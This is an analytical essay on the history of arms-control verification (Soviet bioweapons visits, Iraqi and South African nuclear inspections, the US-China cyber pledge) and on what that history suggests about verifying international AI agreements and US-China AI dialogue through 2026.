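In 1990 Gorbachev invited British and American experts to Biopreparat's sites. The two sides had to negotiate which places the experts could see, for how long and on what terms, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. When the visitors arrived in January 1991, staff at Obolensk kept them out of the plague laboratories and aerosol test chambers, supposedly because of quarantine. At Koltsovo a technician admitted that the institute was working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted him. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that some enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side during these visits, later confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

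In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement that was meant to strengthen the arrangements for such visits. This became known as the trilateral process. Russia said it had ended offensive research and agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the terms included unlimited access, samples, interviews and recordings. A working group was to arrange visits to military sites "on a reciprocal basis", according to a State Department summary republished by the Federation of American Scientists.

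The detailed rules of May 1993 were much tighter. They restricted sampling and recording and introduced *managed access*, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the rule being checked. British and American officials made two trips, in October 1993 and January 1994, and saw four sites. Three of these had close ties to neighbouring facilities, but the Russians defined each site by its legal boundaries. They would open the neighbouring facilities only if the visitors gave up another site.

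Even so, the visitors found large production lines in hardened buildings, aerosol chambers and space for filling weapons. Kelly considers this evidence of violations after 1975, though he says they found no conclusive proof. The visitors never got into a military site.

Russia had insisted on return visits. In February 1994 its experts went to two Pfizer sites in the United States. One had been an American anthrax plant in the Second World War and still contained derelict equipment from the 1940s. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to expose trade secrets, but Pfizer was so worried that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. A British company, Evans Medical, had a similar visit in Liverpool the next month. Government advisers helped it prepare, and it handled the Russian requests comfortably.

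Reciprocity kept the process going for a while, because Russian facility directors could tell their staff that the Americans were opening their facilities too. But it also shifted attention from the state under suspicion to companies that nobody had good reason to suspect, and another round would have meant more visits to such companies. Kelly attributes the failure of the process more to Russia's refusal to describe its past programme fully or open its military sites, and to the two Western governments' loss of interest. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the US government did not answer.

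Pfizer's experience made American drug companies hostile to inspections in general. Kelly counts this hostility among the reasons the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention in 2001.

### Declarations that nobody checks

Since 1987 the convention's members have been supposed to exchange annual declarations, a confidence-building measure that they expanded in 1991. The declarations cover high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Nobody verifies them. Roughly half of the nearly 190 members have filed in recent years, and the share was lower for much of the system's history. A missing declaration is weak evidence of anything, because many states that do not file have little to declare and few people to fill in the forms.

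The Soviet Union took part in the declarations but left out its offensive programme, which was still running in 1988. That year, the newsletter that carried Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* also urged both superpowers to open their "recently declared" defence laboratories to each other's scientists. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomatic sources who said that the United States had also left some sensitive defence research out of its declarations until reporters revealed it in 2001.

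A cheating state can fill in the forms as convincingly as an honest one, so a complete declaration is little evidence of compliance. Declarations are more useful when they can be compared with other information. In 1992, for example, Britain and the United States could compare Russia's form on its past programme with what the defectors had told them, and in the joint statement Russia promised to clarify the form. A false entry also creates a record of the lie, which makes it harder for the state to claim later that there was a misunderstanding.

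Governments have tried for more than thirty years to add real verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Government experts began studying possible measures in 1992, and negotiations on an inspection protocol followed from 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and that December proposed ending the negotiating mandate, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close. Members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention.

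The BWC Working Group held its sixth session in August 2025, and CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among seven topics. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports modest progress by the end of the eighth session in February 2026. By the end of the ninth, in August 2026, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft text at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the newly agreed passages on verification mostly set out what future discussions might cover, so even full agreement on the text would not lead directly to inspections.

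The United Nations' *Session Program* lists the tenth session for 7–11 December 2026. It is the last session before the group's mandate expires, and the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned that if it fails, the whole process could collapse.

The convention still has no good way to tell a true accusation from a false one. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violations, and *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) recounts that the resulting meeting of members reached no consensus on whether the charges had merit. Outside experts have widely dismissed the allegations, but the formal outcome of a justified complaint might have been about as inconclusive.

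### How much AI resembles this case

State A's classified laboratory resembles a Biopreparat institute in several ways. The same engineers can work on a commercial coding assistant and a tool for breaking into networks, much as the same microbiologists could work on vaccines and weapons. The work can be done in a modest building under the name of a university or company. A model's parameters are easy to copy and delete, so the laboratory could remove evidence before a negotiated visit even faster than the Soviet institutes did.

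A microbiologist can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a small vial, but a state that trains a large model from scratch has to buy or make AI chips, house them and supply them with power. The example model in the first section needed ten thousand H100s for about three months. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so outsiders can work from sales and manufacturing records. The Soviet programme had nothing comparable for them to count. But outsiders have much less of this advantage with a laboratory like State A's, which only adapts a borrowed model.

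Yeltsin's admission also took seventeen years, which is longer than large language models have existed. Proof that arrived so late in an AI case would concern systems that had long since been replaced. Insiders might talk sooner in an AI programme, but Pasechnik's defection shows that even the first may take many years to come forward.

Close inspection may also reveal less about AI than it did about biological weapons. The visitors to Obolensk and Pokrov could point to explosive test chambers and hardened production halls that made little sense for the work their hosts described. Chips training a model for cyberattacks look the same as chips training a coding assistant, so an inspector who walked past them would see no similar physical evidence to ask about.

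## Iraq's weapons programmes and South Africa's disarmament

The treaty that the Soviet Union broke by secretly making germ weapons had no inspectors, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Iraq had joined, did. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires every other member to renounce them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq passed these inspections throughout the 1980s while it secretly worked on making uranium for bombs. In 2002 and 2003 several governments wrongly inferred, largely from Iraq's bad record, that it still had banned weapons. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs and then had to convince outsiders that it had kept nothing back.

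### Checking what a state declares

Obtaining the explosive material is the hardest part of making a nuclear bomb, so the IAEA concentrates on tracking uranium and plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and about 90% for a typical bomb. A plant built to enrich uranium for reactors can often be adapted to enrich it for bombs.

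*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the routine, which the IAEA calls *safeguards*. A state first gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear facilities and their floor plans. The operators keep accounts of all nuclear material that arrives, leaves or stays in store. Inspectors check these accounts by counting containers, weighing some, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a store between visits. Inspectors typically visit monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on how quickly the state could turn the material into a weapon.

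Checking a state's declaration works well for the material it lists, because inspectors can test a random sample. Suppose a state declares 1,000 containers but has secretly emptied 20. Inspectors who open about 110 at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container, which is also the IAEA's standard for detecting the removal of the most sensitive material from a declared facility. But inspectors could open all 1,000 and still not learn of a container that the state had left off the list.

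Inspectors therefore distinguish between a declaration's *correctness*, meaning that everything in it is as the state describes, and its *completeness*, meaning that the state has left nothing out. Before 1991, safeguards inspectors checked almost exclusively for correctness.

### Four places at Tuwaitha

Iraq's main nuclear research centre was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In 1981 Israel bombed a large French-built reactor there called Osirak. According to Physics Today, Iraqi officials later said they decided to start a secret enrichment programme because of this attack.

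Iraq also surrounded Tuwaitha with an earth bank at least 30 metres high. The site had hundreds of buildings, but IAEA inspectors had access to only four places: two reactors, a store for fresh fuel and a small pilot fuel plant. Inspectors who confirmed that the declared fuel was in place therefore learned almost nothing about the other buildings. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, Richard Hooper, who inspected the site after the war, recalls that every part of the weapons programme began there.

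In theory the IAEA could have demanded a *special inspection* elsewhere. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, says the agency has almost never done so, because a demand could provoke a crisis with a sovereign government. Romania invited such an inspection in 1992, and North Korea refused one the next year. (Robert Kelley, an American nuclear weapons engineer who inspected both Iraq and South Africa, is not David Kelly, the British microbiologist who visited the Russian sites.)

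The IAEA also knew less than some of its members. Western intelligence had followed Iraq's purchases for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and European newspapers had written about them. American officials knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was secretly producing uranium concentrate, but the IAEA did not. US aircraft bombed the plant on the third night of the 1991 air campaign. Intelligence agencies had missed things too, including a centrifuge facility at Al Furat that Iraq later revealed by accident.

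### What inspectors found after the war

The 1991 ceasefire required Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere at any time and speak to anyone. Iraq's first declaration, on 27 April, was a few paragraphs long and described only activities the IAEA already knew about.

The first team arrived in mid-May. At Tarmiya, a site with an unusually large electricity supply, the inspectors took many photographs but thought they had seen a chemical plant. A veteran of the American wartime bomb programme then studied the pictures in Vienna and recognised two halls laid out for calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with huge magnets. One hall would have enriched uranium to about 5% and the other would have enriched it further.

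In June Iraqi officials denied the second team access to sites, and soldiers fired shots when inspectors followed a truck leaving one of them. The inspectors still photographed its load, which included a calutron magnet. In July Iraq submitted a new declaration that described the Tarmiya plant. According to an inspection report from later that year, published by the United Nations, Iraq had by then declared several hundred tonnes of nuclear material. The records were incomplete because Iraqi staff had moved the material in a hurry to hide it from inspectors.

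The best evidence that Iraq was designing a bomb came from its own files. In September 1991 a mostly American team, guided by US intelligence, searched two office buildings before dawn. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for several days before letting it leave with the documents. Two progress reports on the weapons programme guided inspections for years afterwards.

Iraq continued to deny that its Al Atheer site was for weapons design. Then in August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq tried to pre-empt what he might say by handing over large quantities of documents. Jacques Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that inspectors could finally interview all the relevant staff, whereas Iraq had previously tended to offer a single spokesman for each subject.

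Iraq expected its enrichment programme to be producing large amounts of bomb-grade uranium by the mid-1990s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. It hid the programme from IAEA inspectors for about a decade, and its invasion of Kuwait, not a failed inspection, led to the programme's exposure.

### The Additional Protocol

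In December 1993 the IAEA's governing board endorsed a review of safeguards, which Hooper managed. Its main result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a model agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements.

| | Ordinary safeguards before 1991 | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, related research, makers of key equipment and every building on a nuclear site |
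| Where inspectors can go | Agreed points in declared facilities | Any place on a nuclear site, and some other locations, usually at 24 hours' notice |
| Environmental samples | Not routine | On nuclear sites and, on request, elsewhere |
| What the IAEA concludes | Declared material remains in peaceful use | Also, after a wider review, that it has no indication of undeclared material or activities |

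The protocol still limits inspectors' access. States can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. At places a state has not declared, the IAEA's main right is to take samples. If the state cannot admit inspectors to such a place, it has to try to satisfy them another way, for example at a neighbouring location.

Baute believes inspectors with these powers would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. They probably would have, though Iraq could have responded by moving more of it to places like Tarmiya, which was not on any list.

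Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces with a cloth and analysing the microscopic particles it picks up. Traces of enriched uranium can remain long after the equipment has gone. Baute calls this one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification, but Kelley thinks it added little in Iraq. The first inspectors had no training and scooped up soil, which naturally contains uranium. The IAEA also contaminated several samples, and the results led to false accusations against Iraq. It later adopted strict procedures to prevent this. Sampling Iraq's rivers worked better and gave useful evidence that Iraq was not secretly producing plutonium.

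The biggest change was in what the IAEA tries to conclude. It now checks whether a state's declarations are consistent with trade data, satellite images, published research, tips from governments and its own visits. If they are, it can draw what it calls the *broader conclusion* about the state as a whole. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* quotes the wording, which is that the IAEA has found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities". How reassuring this is depends on how thorough the search was.

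The protocol is also voluntary. By 2023 over half of the NPT's non-nuclear members had one, according to Baker, but many did not. Neither Libya nor Malaysia had one in force in 2003, when Western governments intercepted centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. A Malaysian company had made metal components for the centrifuges. Because the components contained no uranium and Malaysia had no known nuclear programme, the IAEA had not been looking there. Libya then volunteered bomb drawings from Pakistan that Western intelligence had not known about.

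### Weapons that were not there

By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all weapon-usable material from Iraq and destroyed the equipment and buildings made specially for the programme. It kept inspectors in Baghdad from August 1994 until December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Inspectors did not return for almost four years.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The claim was easy to believe because Iraq had lied about enrichment and had denied until 1995 that it ever made biological weapons. It had also destroyed equipment and documents in the summer of 1991 without inspectors present, which Baute considers its most damaging act of concealment. Inspectors later had to dig up the remains in the desert to work out what Iraq once had.

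The new accusations depended heavily on old information. Kelley recalls that many of the tips governments gave inspectors in 2002 were suspicions his colleagues had resolved a decade earlier. Experienced analysts in Washington had moved on, and their successors did not know which leads had already been resolved. Baute adds that without inspectors in the country, analysts could assume the worst about an ambiguous purchase or accept a defector's story at face value.

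Some of the rumours were almost impossible to disprove, because a state can refute a charge about a specific building but can't show that every possible hiding place is empty. During the 1990s informants reported uranium buried in unspecified graveyards and weapons factories under Saddam's palaces. Others suspected a reactor beneath a housing complex, so French military divers searched the Tigris for its cooling pipes and found nothing. The inspectors refused to dig up graveyards on such weak evidence, and critics then cited the refusal as proof that the inspectors were not trying.

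Bayes' rule shows why this mattered. Suppose a government is only 10% confident that Iraq has disarmed. With the likelihood ratio of 4.75 used earlier for a clean inspection, one clean result would raise its confidence to 35%, and three independent ones would raise it to 92%. But a government that thinks Iraq can hide anything will expect a clean result whether or not Iraq is cheating. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it will still be 10% confident after any number of clean inspections.

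Inspections resumed in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that his team had made 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He asked for more time to finish the investigation, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Kelley and Baute have reason to defend their own inspections, but the Survey Group worked for a government that had gone to war over these weapons and wanted to find them, so its failure to find any is strong evidence that Iraq no longer had them.

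The Survey Group also judged that Saddam had hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended. If so, Iraq's past conduct was a fair guide to his intentions but not to the weapons he had. Analysts who reasoned mainly from that conduct gave too little weight to how sanctions and inspections had changed what Iraq could do.

Kelley disagrees with commentators who blame Saddam for the error and argue that he deliberately left doubt about his weapons to deter his enemies. In his experience, Iraqi officials insisted in 2002 and 2003 that all nuclear work had stopped after 1991, and they worked hard to help inspectors confirm it. But Iraq had lied so often before that its truthful denials were hard to distinguish from its earlier lies.

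### South Africa opens its records

South Africa built its bombs before it joined the NPT, so building them did not violate the treaty. The IAEA had been inspecting only a research reactor, a laboratory complex and a nuclear power station there, and it never found any weapons activity because, as in Iraq, the weapons work was done elsewhere.

The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) gives the chronology. Between 1979 and 1989, South Africa completed six simple gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and made the uranium core for a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle them in February 1990. By 6 September 1991, technicians had melted down the uranium and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa had joined the NPT that July, and its safeguards agreement took effect ten days after the last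 uranium was returned.

In October South Africa sent the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material. The list included the uranium from the bombs but did not mention the bombs themselves. This omission broke no rule, because the agreement covered the material a state held and not its history. A declaration can be legally complete and still leave out what other governments most want to know.

The first check, described in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), shows how easily inspectors can miss such an omission. Acting on a tip, the team asked to see an air force target range at Vastrap in the Kalahari desert. The hosts agreed and showed them a building they described as a store and workshop. The inspectors took samples and reported no evidence that anyone had used the site to test nuclear explosives. That was accurate, but South Africa had sunk two shafts there in the 1970s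 to test them and had never used the shafts. The team had received access to every place it requested, and its report did not mention a weapons programme.

De Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. Officials had finished destroying most of its secret documents the day before. He then invited the IAEA to investigate, and his government opened every place the inspectors asked to visit.

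Their most important task was to find out whether South Africa had made more bomb-grade uranium than it admitted. Uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must leave in the product or in the waste, apart from what sticks to the equipment. Inspectors can therefore compare the two sides:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

A hypothetical plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kg of uranium-235. Its records show 290 kg of uranium-235 in the product and another 399 kg in the waste, based on 99.7 tonnes of waste at 0.40%. About 22 kg is missing, and the IAEA treats 25 kg in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. If the waste really contained 0.42%, the gap would be only about 2 kg, so a small error in measuring waste can make it look as if someone has stolen nearly enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

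The managers of South Africa's pilot plant had put little value on the waste and had never set up a proper system for checking measurements of it. The inspectors' first calculation in 1992 showed a discrepancy. They then reviewed many thousands of operating records, including data on electricity use and a shutdown of almost two years, to estimate how much the plant could have produced while it was running. By September 1993 they considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with the plant's capacity.

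Weapons experts on the team interviewed senior staff and compared their accounts with surviving documents. They traced the highly enriched uranium from the Atomic Energy Corporation to the state arms company and back. They also compared each bomb's construction logbook with the lists made when workers dismantled the bombs, and checked the identification numbers on the remaining parts.

This left several gaps. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, or how workers dismantled the first bomb. The balance at a second enrichment plant, which made reactor fuel, was still unresolved. South Africa also refused to discuss its foreign suppliers, because people and companies still in the country could have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions. The IAEA did not draw its broader conclusion until 2010, and it was still measuring some of the waste in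 2012. (By then outsiders could no longer easily review the original work. The IAEA had lost its files on the day-to-day inspections in the late 1990s and shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008.)

Both South Africa and Iraq destroyed weapons and documents before inspectors could examine them, yet other governments believed South Africa much more readily, partly because it could show inspectors its uranium and thousands of matching operating records. It had also come forward voluntarily and had not been caught lying to the IAEA about its inventory. Politics mattered too. Kelley points out that South Africa was allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection, whereas the United States removed even a single cylinder of unenriched uranium compound from Libya.

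### What carries over to AI chips

A 2023 paper by Baker, who later led the RAND study of six possible layers of verification, was an early attempt to apply this history to AI. It considers a relatively easy case, training on thousands of specialised chips with monitoring mechanisms built into the hardware. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. Disclosing the locations of data centres, for example, would have precedents. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missiles were based.

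Baker recommends that engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets, and that governments set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can expand. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the Additional Protocol came only after Iraq had exposed the gaps in ordinary safeguards. Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspection would be similar to those of nuclear safeguards or lower. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

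He reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, though that record would not include undetected evasions. He acknowledges that governments are likely to accept less cost and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least until they take its dangers more seriously.

The comparison is weakest where inspectors relied on the physical properties of nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track, and particles can reveal old work in a building that has since been emptied. Inspectors may be able to count chips much as they count fuel rods, but a forbidden training run does not use chips up, and they carry no trace of it once the operator has wiped their memory. Electricity records could help inspectors estimate how heavily a data centre had been used, as they did for South Africa's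 enrichment plant, but not what it was used for.

Unlike uranium, software can also be copied. When South Africa returned its uranium to civilian stores, inspectors could weigh it and know that the same metal was not inside a hidden bomb. They could not know whether somebody had kept a copy of the bomb drawings, but drawings are of little use without the uranium. A copied AI model needs no comparably rare ingredient, so a state could delete a banned model in front of inspectors and go on using a copy.

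## Pledges between the United States and China, 2015 to 2026

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal intellectual property by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". No inspectors checked compliance, and the people who had to keep the promise worked in secret. When a trade secret is stolen, as when an AI model is copied, the owner still has the original and may never notice the theft.

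The pledge was also narrow, because it let both governments go on hacking for military and political intelligence. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently copied the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and the pledge would have allowed that. The theft of an engine design is harder to classify, because the design could help both an air force and an airliner manufacturer. Whether the pledge allowed it might depend on who received the files and why.

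The two leaders also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime, and they set up regular ministerial talks with a hotline for urgent cases. These measures gave neither side a way to check what the other's hackers were doing.

### What the security firms counted

Most of the public evidence on compliance comes from private firms that companies hire to find intruders. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American firm FireEye counted 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its government. The number of networks it tracked that had active intruders fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

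That is a very large drop, but it began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye still saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. A rival firm, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to China had tried to enter seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge. The first attempt came the day after the two leaders spoke.

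These counts include only detected intrusions. A fall from 60 to ten could therefore mean that intrusions fell by five-sixths, or that they fell by two-thirds while the hackers became half as likely to be detected.

By 2018 the US government said that the thefts had continued or resumed. In March the US Trade Representative concluded, in a report that became the legal basis for tariffs on Chinese goods, that China was still stealing commercial secrets by hacking. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said that attacks had fallen sharply after the pledge but that China was now well outside its terms. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, to break into firms that manage other companies' computers, where a single breach could give access to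 many clients' networks.

Analysts have offered four main explanations for the early fall.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge | Counts stayed low for months afterwards | The fall began in 2014 |
| American pressure | Prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and officials threatened sanctions just before Xi's visit | Some groups carried on regardless |
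| Military reorganisation | Xi moved army hackers into a new force at the end of 2015 and was curbing corruption and private moonlighting | The new force came after most of the fall |
| Better concealment | Later campaigns used less visible routes, such as service providers | It does not easily explain why familiar groups went quiet |

Pressure fits the timing best, and the threat of sanctions probably also helped persuade Xi to make the pledge. Joyce's remark is some evidence that the fall was partly real, because he could see classified intelligence and had no obvious reason to give Beijing credit. But even though several firms were watching the victims' networks, nobody can say, more than a decade later, how much the pledge or any other cause contributed.

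### Accusations in both directions

China has accused the United States of the same conduct. In December 2024 its national computer emergency centre said that an American intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from two Chinese organisations, one that designs advanced materials and one that works on energy technology. Files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had already shown in 2014 that the NSA had entered the servers of the telecoms company Huawei. American officials replied that they do not pass such material to American companies.

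To prove a breach of the 2015 pledge, an accuser must show both who broke in and that the government meant to help a business. The Chinese centre published technical details about the intrusions but offered little to show that an American company benefited. American indictments are usually more detailed, but most of the defendants have never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence against them. In 2017, prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals over thefts, including that of satellite-navigation designs from the American company Trimble. One of the thefts took place within months of the pledge and looks plainly commercial, but in the indictment prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese state of ordering it.

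American prosecutors have proved a few of their allegations at trial. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine secrets. He worked mainly by recruiting employees, so his case shows that the state wanted such secrets but is weaker evidence of hacking.

The dispute has now reached AI companies. The US Treasury recently imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups for allegedly stealing trade secrets, and China's commerce ministry said the charge had no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The two governments still have no investigator they both accept.

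### Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their diplomats and security officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

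On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had adopted this policy in 2022, and there was no public sign that China planned to let a machine launch its missiles. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow agreement, because it required neither side to give up anything it was known to want.

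The sentence also leaves out most of the ways AI could affect a nuclear decision. Software could scan radar data, rate the threat and recommend a launch, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation. In that case, either government could still truthfully say that a human had made the decision.

### Washington and Shenzhen

The next official talks came in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held an AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another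 round in November.

The American account, in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), was similar but called the technology "super intelligence", now Trump's preferred name for AI. The bigger problem was that both accounts omitted which incidents were serious enough for the channel and what one side would tell the other. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained either point.

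Officials had not settled these details by mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the channel was not yet working and the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

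Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that some minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When they asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

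The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a more specific rule, which he described in two ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

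The first rule would require a person to take part in every decision about a target. Under the second, a general could approve an operation in the morning and let drones choose their own targets for the rest of the day. Neither wording specifies what the person must know or whether they must have time to refuse.

It is hard to tell how firmly China accepted either version. VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding, and Udinmwen notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent and He, who also run the trade talks, have no military command. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

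The official dialogue was due to resume on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Public reporting does not establish whether the meeting took place, and no result is known. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published by Caixin on 24 November, suggested that the two governments next take up the harder subject of what developers must do before they release a system.

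### What Incidents at Sea did without inspections

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) accepts that the September measures contain no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She argues they should be judged as confidence-building measures, which can be worth having even if neither side can prove the other is complying with them.

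The US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea is probably the best Cold War example. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and aircraft flew low over rival ships. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. A captain who saw a missile launcher turn towards his ship had only minutes to decide whether it was a threat or a prank.

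The American and Soviet navies signed their agreement on incidents at sea in May 1972. It required captains to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns, missiles or torpedo tubes at the other side. It did not limit the number or type of ships. The navies promised to warn shipping several days ahead of dangerous exercises. They exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review complaints.

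John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the agreement, because the navies published no consistent counts and US-Soviet relations also improved for part of that period. But the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped, so both navies evidently found them useful.

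The agreement could not settle a dispute about the law. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The United States said its ships had a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters, and the Soviet Union said they did not.

The Incidents at Sea agreement needed no inspectors because the victim of a breach was always there to see it. If a Soviet ship cut across an American ship's bow, the American crew photographed it, and the United States could show the pictures at the next meeting. The two sides also had similar ships and fears, so each could punish a breach by doing the same thing back.

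Some AI incidents would be visible in the same way. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital might notice and complain. Scharre and Horowitz (2021), two American defence analysts, suggested an agreement on autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles modelled on the naval one. It could set rules for how these machines behave when they meet, and the other side could observe that behaviour. But this approach does not work for State A's classified laboratory, because State B might see nothing until the untested model causes damage.

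### What an incident channel would need

An incident channel is for cases where one side sees the damage but cannot tell whether it was deliberate. The Moscow–Washington hotline, a teleprinter link that opened in 1963, served this purpose during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. After an attack on the American ship *Liberty*, the Soviet government could see US aircraft heading for the area but could not tell why. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

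A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two defence ministries had had a dedicated telephone line since 2008.

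Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

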